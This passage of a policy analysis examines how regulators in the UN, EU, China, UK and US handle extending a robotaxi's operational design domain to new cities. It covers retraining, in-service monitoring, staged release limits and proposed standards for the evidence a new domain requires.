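The required level of safety can change with the domain. R185 and GTR 26 compare the system with a competent and careful human driver. Under the EU's existing rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

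Suppose a system has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles in both Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If an authority used such local averages for the EU comparison, the system would fail in Phoenix and pass in San Francisco. An operator moving to a city with safer traffic could therefore fail the comparison even if its system performed as well as before.

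A competent and careful driver is a steadier benchmark because it depends less on how well local people drive, but someone has to decide how such a driver would behave on unfamiliar streets. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a July 2026 proposal for the UN guidance would have manufacturers explain how they define this driver and allow for national differences. A manufacturer would then need to justify using a model of careful driving in Japan if it was built from German motorway data.

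### "No new behaviours or traffic flows"

A draft guidance document accompanying both UN texts explains how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and report incidents, but it adds no new obligations, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Its commentary on the safety case paragraph (7.3.1.3 in R185, 5.3.1.3 in GTR 26) contained the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows".

In April 2026 WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed a broader version in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal would change the phrase to "no new behaviours or traffic flows density or dynamic element types" and mention traffic behaviour alongside traffic laws. WMG argues that the original sentence was factually wrong because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

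The phrase seems to set a condition for relying on an existing safety case in a new area. If nothing on the list is new, the manufacturer can argue that its earlier analysis still applies. But WMG's proposal covers only what has to stay the same, not which test results a manufacturer may carry over when the condition is met. Even if it did cover those results, an authority probably would not have to accept them, because the guidance creates no obligations.

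Applied to the robotaxi's second city, the two wordings might work like this:

| Difference in the second city | Original wording | WMG's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who edge out at junctions | New behaviour | New behaviour |
| Many more cyclists after dark | Arguably a new traffic flow | New density |
| Trams | Unclear | New type of dynamic element |
| Light rain on 120 days a year instead of 15 | Not covered | Not covered |
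| Stone house fronts, unfamiliar traffic-light housings | Not covered | Not covered |

WMG's wording is better because it covers new kinds of road user and traffic density, which is one important part of the scenario mix. The gap in the last row is serious for learned software, which tends to do worse on unfamiliar streets. A city with familiar traffic but unfamiliar buildings could meet either version of the condition, and the software could still perform worse there.

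In a companion proposal of the same title, WMG proposed that the guidance cover links between the values of ODD attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The robotaxi's lower speed limit in rain is such a link, and specifying it properly might have exposed the gap for roads that are still wet after the rain stops.

The guidance is not final. GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, forwarded it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). R185 could therefore be in force for about two months before WP.29 agrees on how to interpret it. Some countries wanted the guidance earlier, while others worried that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

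### Changing a system that already has approval

UN vehicle regulations generally require a manufacturer to report any modification of an approved type to the authority that approved it. The authority then decides whether it can extend the approval and whether it needs more tests. A larger ODD changes the description on which the safety case is based, so the manufacturer should expect the authority to examine the change. The UN has left some questions for the next phase of its work, including what size of software update should trigger a new assessment.

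Retraining for the new city counts as a change too. According to a paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model is a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess again, then distribute under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. According to the same summary, regulated safety systems cannot be trained continuously in the field. By that account, a manufacturer could not use the adaptation during driving that Fang and colleagues tested, at least in an approved vehicle carrying passengers.

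Under the EU rules, approval-relevant software has an identification number, so an authority can check which version a car is running. Vehicles count as the same type unless they differ in the system's characteristics and design or in features that significantly affect its performance. The definition does not include location, so an unchanged robotaxi remains the same type in another city. However, the application includes the ODD, and approval for one ODD does not show that the vehicle is safe in a larger one. A retrained model is harder to classify because its behaviour may change everywhere it drives even if its architecture stays the same.

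### Reporting after the launch

R185 and GTR 26 require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Vehicles must also record safety data. The draft guidance includes report templates and thresholds for critical events.

After a system enters a new domain, monitoring is most useful if the figures are reported separately for each domain. Suppose a fleet drives 19 million km in its old city, with 2 reportable events per million km, and 1 million km in a new city, with 6 per million km. The fleet-wide rate is 2.2, only 10% higher than before, although the new city's rate is three times the old city's. An authority that receives only the combined figures could easily miss the problem.

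Crashes are also rare, so detecting a problem by counting them takes a long time. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs), based on an American driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and estimated time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures could reveal problems in a new city before anybody is hurt. But the dataset recorded human drivers. Normal following distances also vary from place to place, so a threshold set in one city might produce too many or too few alarms in another.

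In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the current version, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Its follow-up, which also covers driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The order helps NHTSA find defects, but crash counts without matching mileage cannot show whether a system is more dangerous in one city than in another.

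### The EU's predefined areas

The EU's 2022 regulation allows type approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route between fixed points, and parking themselves. Robotaxis fall under the first. Member States need not define any areas, and they can still regulate the vehicles' operation in traffic and in local transport services. A robotaxi with EU-wide type approval may therefore still be unable to operate in a particular city.

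A small-series scheme has also capped registrations of a vehicle type at 1,500 per year across the Union, but this does little to limit exposure in one city. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 200 km a day, they would cover about 110 million km in a year, and the cap does not stop an operator from concentrating them in its newest city. A mileage limit for each city, like the ones Waymo's Safety Board can impose, would control that risk more directly.

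*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 2026, mainly changes the rules for automated parking. The earlier text confined these systems to predefined parking facilities, while the new one refers to an operational design domain instead. The European Commission plans to lift the small-series limit for automated parking first, because the technology is available and the UN has adopted suitable steering and braking rules.

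The parking rules require the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. If a garage opened a floor with a steeper ramp, the manufacturer would have to assess the change. Vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit if the car park requires one. The approval authority sets the pass marks and may require additional scenarios from the ODD. These provisions do not apply to robotaxis on city streets, where a change to the domain can matter much more.

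Manufacturers can consult *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) for guidance. This report from the Commission's research service includes an addendum on approval tests and the ODD, but it does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. R185 could eventually become another route to EU approval or a requirement for it, since EU law can incorporate UN regulations in either way (European Commission, 2025). Covington's lawyers expect the EU to incorporate R185 soon.

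### China and the United Kingdom

China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries at automation levels 3 and 4, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at GRVA said the national rules were based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions.

A level 4 vehicle that cannot continue must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A developer extending a system from broad avenues to narrow old streets would need to show that the vehicle can still find a suitable place to stop. China belongs to the UN's 1998 vehicle regulation treaty but not the 1958 one, so it does not have to accept an R185 approval from Europe or Japan.

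Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties approval more closely to location. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally, and the authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which it may drive itself. Using the vehicle this way in a city outside those locations requires a new decision. The government plans to have the full regulatory system running in the second half of 2027.

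The Act also provides for automated passenger service permits, which last up to five years and name the areas where a service may run. A service that resembles a taxi or minicab also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The UK is a party to the 1958 treaty, so a foreign R185 approval could help with the vehicle's technical approval, but it would not replace the British authorisation or the permit.

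### The United States and California

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. If a robotaxi has ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, its manufacturer needs no federal approval to operate it in another city.

NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving in March 2026. By law, such a standard must be objective and include test procedures that manufacturers can use to check compliance, which would make it quite different from the UN texts. A test that is the same for every manufacturer could identify a system that brakes badly everywhere, but it would probably reveal little about how a system performs in a particular city.

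Federal approval matters more for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, which may need an exemption from the standards. NHTSA used to set the terms of an exemption once, if at all, for the vehicle's whole life. With some exemptions, it now issues an initial "operational authorization" whose terms it can later widen or tighten. A company might start at low speed in one district and request broader terms as its system improves.

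This is a sensible way to match permission to evidence, and it lets NHTSA react quickly if problems arise. The drawback is that the public has less chance to scrutinize later steps. NHTSA must publish the original application and invite comments, but it mentions no such requirement for later authorizations, which may cover a much larger domain than the one the public commented on.

States add their own rules. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses passenger services, including paid rides. The DMV approves deployment only within a specific ODD, so Waymo needed it to approve a larger ODD before opening in San Diego. The DMV can also withdraw approval for part of an ODD, as it did with freeways.

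The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley. Depending on the bill's final terms, a system could then enter new states with fewer separate decisions. The effect on safety would depend on what NHTSA asked for in place of the state reviews.

### The robotaxi under two regimes

Suppose the dry city is in Spain and the wetter one in Germany, and the operator wants to add cobbles and rain of 5 mm/h to the ODD. The manufacturer takes the change to the Spanish authority that granted the type approval. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, that authority decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one. The authority would need the new ODD, the relevant scenarios and hazards, and validation results for wet cobbles and heavier rain.

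German authorities must recognise the resulting type approval, but German law also requires the competent authority in the federal state to approve the operating area before the operator can run the service. That authority can consider whether the streets suit the vehicle, but it does not redo the whole technical assessment.

R185 also distinguishes the authority that grants an approval from those that receive it. At GRVA's January session, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to receiving ones. According to UNECE, the British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant approvals. A country may therefore have to recognise an assessment that its own staff could not perform. However, recognition does not enlarge the ODD. If a Japanese approval covers only streets in Osaka, it gives a French authority that accepts it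 no evidence of how the system would perform in Lyon.

Suppose the dry city is in Arizona and the wetter one is in California. The federal certification is valid in both states, but the operator still needs California's permits, and California does not have to accept Arizona's decision to let the service run. The operator can submit its Arizona record as evidence, but the DMV will want a description of the California ODD and evidence that the system can handle it.

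| | Spain to Germany | Arizona to California |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Spanish authority amends the approval or requires a new one | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA decides only if the vehicle needs an exemption |
| Use on the streets | Authority in the German state approves the area | California DMV issues testing and deployment permits |
| Paid rides | German passenger-transport rules | California Public Utilities Commission |
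| Evidence about the new ODD | Safety case, scenarios and test results, mainly for the Spanish authority | ODD description and test evidence, mainly for the DMV |
| Must the second place accept the first decision? | Yes for the vehicle, no for its operation | Yes for federal certification, no for Arizona's permission |

The two regimes differ most in who examines the driving software. In Europe, a specialist authority assesses it once and others rely on the result, so a mistaken assessment in Spain could affect every country that recognises the approval. California makes its own assessment, which gives some protection against another state's mistake but means more work for the operator. Neither regime guarantees a review when only the scenario mix changes. If the approved ODD already includes night driving, light rain and a whole city, an operator that moves most of its fleet from dry afternoons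 to rainy nights may not need further approval.

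## What would a standard for extending a domain have to require?

Current rules leave each authority to decide how much new evidence a larger ODD needs. A standard could narrow that discretion. It might require operators to compare the two domains in a common vocabulary, supply more evidence for larger changes, and limit how much they rely on old results. It might also require them to test in places absent from the training data, revalidate monitors, and release vehicles in stages, with fixed limits for halting the release. The standard would also have to define when retraining makes the software a new system. Tests in unfamiliar places and repeat tests after retraining would probably prevent the most serious mistakes, though a good limit on the use of old evidence is harder to set.

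UN experts begin a second phase of work on R185 and GTR 26 in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with end-to-end systems on the agenda (GlobalAutoRegs lists the topics). They aim to propose amendments by the end of October 2027 and to finish a year later, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. GRVA expects the first new drafts by January 2028. R185 is expected to enter into force about a year after GRVA's January 2026 session, so if the amendments take as long, they might apply from early 2029.

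### A declared comparison of the domains

The operator would give the authority a list of the attributes of the validated and proposed domains, in the same format, with an estimate of how often each condition occurs in each domain. The estimates would let the authority see when a move changes only how often conditions occur, such as a move to a city with far more light rain.

The UN is already considering the common vocabulary. In May 2026 the experts' list of future work included an "ODD description taxonomy", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later version, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, has "consistent Operational Design Domain description" instead. The newer wording may be weaker, since manufacturers could describe their domains consistently without all using the same categories. A shared vocabulary would take little work because ISO 34503 already supplies one.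 The UK has also pointed out that the UN texts don't define "area of operation" (GlobalAutoRegs), which is a problem for any rule about moving to a new area.

The mix of scenarios affects failure rates, which suggests that a standard would have to require an estimate of how often each scenario occurs in the new domain. This would cost more than comparing the domains' attributes alone, because the operator would need traffic surveys, weather records and some local driving. Even a complete comparison would miss unfamiliar house fronts, because the vocabulary used to describe domains has no attribute for them.

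### More evidence for larger changes

A standard could match the evidence to the kind of change. The following grading is an inference from how each change affects the failure rate:

| Change | Example | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| New mix | Night service in the dry city | Reweighted old results, with more tests of conditions that have become common |
| New place | Service on the second city's modern streets | Local tests, including familiar kinds of scenario |
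| New attribute value | Cobbles | Hazard analysis and tests on cobbles, without credit from the old record |
| New software or sensors | Retrained perception | The old city's tests again, as well as local ones |

The requirements are cumulative, so a retrained robotaxi driving on cobbles in the second city would have to meet every requirement in the table. This would stop an operator from treating a move to another city as an administrative change. It would also mean more work for authorities, which would have to settle disputes about how to classify a change. The UN work list includes "system updates and thresholds", which could lead to a rule for the software row.

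Operators could also split a large extension into small ones. If each step could raise the failure rate by 10% without a full review, ten steps could multiply it by about 2.6. The standard should therefore require each step to be compared with the last version that an authority fully assessed.

### Advance approval for planned changes

American medical-device law offers a way to reduce the burden of frequent updates. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get approval for specified changes before making them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact.

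For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on more scans and commit to missing no more than 5% of tumours in a stated test. If the new version met the limit, the maker could release it without another application. If it missed 6%, the maker could not simply relax the limit. FDA's December 2024 edition treats failing to meet the criteria as a deviation from the plan, and releasing the change anyway would probably require a new application.

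The law also guards against gradual drift. When approval depends on similarity to an existing device, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version approved before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the new reference only after its own full review.

Such a plan would suit a robotaxi that stays in one city. The developer could retrain its perception network every few months and release each version that passed the agreed tests. The plan would suit expansion to a new city less well, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. FDA also considers most changes to a device's approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for) too hard to assess in advance. A tumour detector retrained on the same kind of scan will receive roughly the inputs its maker expects, but an operator that has never driven in a city doesn't know all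 the ways it differs and so can't write a test for each.

Comparing a new city to a new hospital works better for a company that already operates in many cities and wants to add another of the same kind. FDA does not normally approve a device separately for each hospital, and its guidance lets a plan include local versions if the manufacturer explains which local factors call for them. The manufacturer can collect scans from many hospitals and test each new version on them, because the software's output doesn't alter the scan. But recordings test driving software only partly, because a car's decisions affect what happens next, and most operators have driven in only a few cities.

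### A ceiling on old evidence

Without a limit on how many local tests old results can replace, methods such as discounted priors would let a long enough record replace all of them. A simple rule would set the limit at a tenth, so the operator would have to run at least 2,696 of the 2,995 scenarios in the new city. Both the rule and the one-tenth figure are inferences. A tenth is roughly how much testing conservative Bayesian methods saved when unchanged software moved to easier conditions.

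The ceiling would mainly burden operators with strong evidence. For the confident company in Salako and colleagues' example, a ceiling of one tenth would raise the fatality-free miles needed in the second city from about 17 million to 68 million. The ceiling would work better as a default that an applicant could exceed with direct evidence about the new streets, though the assessor would then have to judge that evidence.

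### Places the model has not seen

The operator would have to test in districts that supplied no training data, and tell the authority where its training data came from. Otherwise, a model that had memorised particular streets could appear able to drive on any street. The FDA already makes a similar recommendation for medical software, that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. For driving, the rule is an inference from Poh and colleagues' experiments on memorised locations. In a paper for the UN's AI group, Germany and Japan recommended requirements for datasets (GlobalAutoRegs), which could include keeping training and test locations separate.

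The number of places tested matters as well as the number of scenarios. If the car handles 59 randomly chosen junctions correctly, the operator can be 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than 5% of the city's junctions under the same conditions.

If an operator's cars will eventually train on every street they serve, a test in districts reserved from training may understate how well they will drive on those streets. But roadworks and new buildings change streets, and the test gives some idea of how the cars will drive when their training data is out of date. The main drawback is that the operator can't train on useful data from the reserved districts.

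### Monitors and stopping limits

A rule to revalidate monitors for a new domain is inferred from experiments in which the same kind of monitor missed far more errors on some data than on others. It would stop operators from relying on alarm thresholds that no longer suit the surroundings. Testing whether a monitor detects conditions such as rain takes fairly little work, but testing whether it detects perception errors requires people to label local data.

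The European Commission has proposed guidance that would let authorities run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it (GlobalAutoRegs). These tests could check whether the robotaxi recognises heavy rain, and the rule would make such a check compulsory after a move. What the vehicle does after a correct alarm also needs attention. In October 2026 the UK listed open questions about when a system should deactivate after leaving its ODD and how the vehicle should record it.

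Staged release has more direct support. It is the idea behind "confidence bootstrapping", and Waymo's Safety Board can cap mileage in a new city. The European Commission's October proposals would add an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and link monitoring results to a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs). The requirement to set stopping limits before launch is an inference from these practices. It would prevent an operator from explaining away early incidents to keep a service running.

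The limits are hard to set because serious events are rare. Suppose 2 reportable events per million km are acceptable and the first stage covers 500,000 km:

| Pause the service at | Chance of pausing an acceptable service | Chance of pausing one with 6 events per million km |
|---|---|---|
| Second event | 26% | 80% |
| Third event | 8% | 58% |

A stricter limit catches more bad services but also interrupts more good ones. Near misses could give an earlier warning, and the Commission wants to add such leading indicators to the UN texts. Operators could respond to some failures without a statistical limit. If one car enters a closed motorway lane, the operator could keep the fleet away from similar closures until it knows why the car did so.

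### When does retraining make a new system?

Three proposals to the UN take different approaches. The AI group's draft reference document would require a new assessment of every retrained model. The Netherlands would rely more on the manufacturer's processes. On 2 October Japan proposed separate work on end-to-end systems.

The Dutch presentation, dated 22 October 2026, describes an *AI management system* that would operate alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates (GlobalAutoRegs). It would cover how a manufacturer manages data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors vehicles. The aim is to avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for every model update. This would save manufacturers and authorities time and let manufacturers correct faults sooner.

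A good process can still produce a bad model. Waymo's elaborate release procedure did not prevent the school-bus fault. A public authority might have missed the fault too, unless it tested how the new version responded to school buses. The most useful safeguard is therefore a fixed set of tests repeated on each new version, regardless of who runs them.

Japan's paper proposes no requirement yet, but it sets out three steps: identify the issues, discuss them along with possible special requirements, and then amend the rules. It notes that it is hard to see how an end-to-end model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It also notes that these systems depend less on detailed maps, which makes deployment cheaper. Developers could therefore enter new cities faster using the kind of software that is hardest to examine.

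The difficulty of finding causes could soon affect approval. Under guidance proposed by SAE International, a manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests and show, before approval, that it had dealt with the system's part in the collision. The developer of an end-to-end model may be unable to identify a faulty component. It could instead test the retrained model on many variations of the collision, then repeat its earlier tests to check that nothing else had become worse. In the AI group, Canada has suggested listing the loss of old abilities after retraining among the risks of AI.

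A workable rule, again an inference, would treat every retrained model as a new version and require it to pass agreed tests in every city it serves. The model would need a new approval only if it failed a test, if its sensors or basic design changed, or if its ODD grew. Testing would increase with the number of cities. If each city required 2,995 failure-free scenarios, a company in 14 cities would need about 42,000 for every update, most of them in a simulator. Urgent corrections would need an exception, perhaps with restricted service until the tests are complete.

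The UN's AI group is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Its formal document is due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). American carmakers want the document to inform later debate without anticipating any requirements.

### Approving the driving system apart from the vehicle

In October the UK also raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a *separate technical unit*, much as authorities approve tyres and lamps. A supplier could then sell one system to several carmakers without a full assessment for each vehicle. But the UK paper also notes that requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that legal responsibility could become unclear, and that one company might withhold information from the other.

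Withheld information would be a particular problem for domain extensions, because a carmaker that does not know where the supplier collected its training data cannot choose test streets that are new to the model. The vehicle also affects the results, since a heavier one may need more distance to stop and a higher camera records the road from another angle. The UK suggests sharing safety-management requirements and validating the system in each vehicle, which would address the differences between vehicles but not the missing information about training data.

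### Fixed tests or a case-by-case argument

The dispute behind many of these proposals is whether a standard should set tests and pass marks or let each manufacturer argue its own safety case. Fixed tests make results comparable, and an authority with few specialists can apply them. Germany and Japan recommended defined criteria and thresholds for AI in vehicles, with measures that match the risk. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA, classifies the disturbances a car may meet and describes a scenario database, which could provide material for common tests.

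Manufacturers can tune their software to a known test, or keep trying until they pass. If a manufacturer submits ten inadequate versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Test lists also become outdated. The European Union's 2022 rules rely heavily on traffic scenarios for each use case and call for regular reviews of their use cases. Even an up-to-date pass mark can be too lenient in a city where the tested hazard is more common.

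A safety case can address local hazards that a common list leaves out, and the UN guidance leans towards this approach. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical sample sizes from a passage on testing the fallback response. Manufacturers would instead explain their choice and number of scenarios. Another proposed passage, though, encourages them to show how they calculated the number of test participants. A third states that no single item, such as a list of scenario types, can establish coverage.

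The drawback is that the result depends on the assessor. The UK found that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa, so authorities may fill the gaps differently. GRVA has set up a workshop where authorities can compare interpretations until November 2028. The workshop can recommend changes but cannot make one authority adopt another's interpretation.

The choice between a detailed safety case and a standard list depends largely on whether assessors can recognise a weak argument. An authority with experts and full access to the data gains more from a safety case, while a less experienced one needs protection against a persuasive manufacturer. A standard could fix the procedure and a minimum amount of evidence, but leave most scenarios to the safety case. Developers would report every attempt, including failed ones, and the assessor would choose some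 test sites after the developer had frozen the software. That would make it much harder to train the software for the test, though assessors and developers could still disagree about the minimum evidence.

### The rules applied to the robotaxi

The rules might work as follows for the retrained robotaxi's move to the wetter city. The number of districts and the release limits are invented.

| Rule | What the operator does |
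|---|---|
| Comparison | Declares the cobbles, tram lanes, heavier and more frequent rain, narrow lanes and night-time cyclists, and adds pictures of typical streets |
| Evidence by type of change | Leaves cobbles, tram lanes and rain of 5 mm/h outside the ODD for now, which avoids the need to show that the car drives well in them |
| Old evidence | Repeats the dry city's tests with the retrained model, then counts them as at most 299 of the 2,995 local scenarios |
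| Unseen places | Takes no training data from four of the city's 20 districts, and tests the car at 59 or more junctions there |
| Monitors | Tests the response to 2.5 mm/h of rain, and has people label 1,000 local inputs to find missed errors |
| Staged release | Limits the first stage to 500,000 km, and pauses at the second reportable event or the first entry into a tram lane |
| Later retraining | Tests each new version in both cities before release |

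With 50 cars each driving 200 km a day, the first stage would last 50 days. If run only in summer, it would include little of the winter rain that prompted many of the tests, so the operator would need a separate winter stage.

The reserved districts also limit how many times the developer can try again. Suppose the car fails at several junctions in two of them, and the developer retrains the model on those recordings. Those districts are no longer unseen, so the next test has to use the other two. After a second failure, the developer would have to find new test streets or stop using the recordings for training. Dividing the reserve into smaller areas would allow more attempts, but each test would cover fewer kinds of street.
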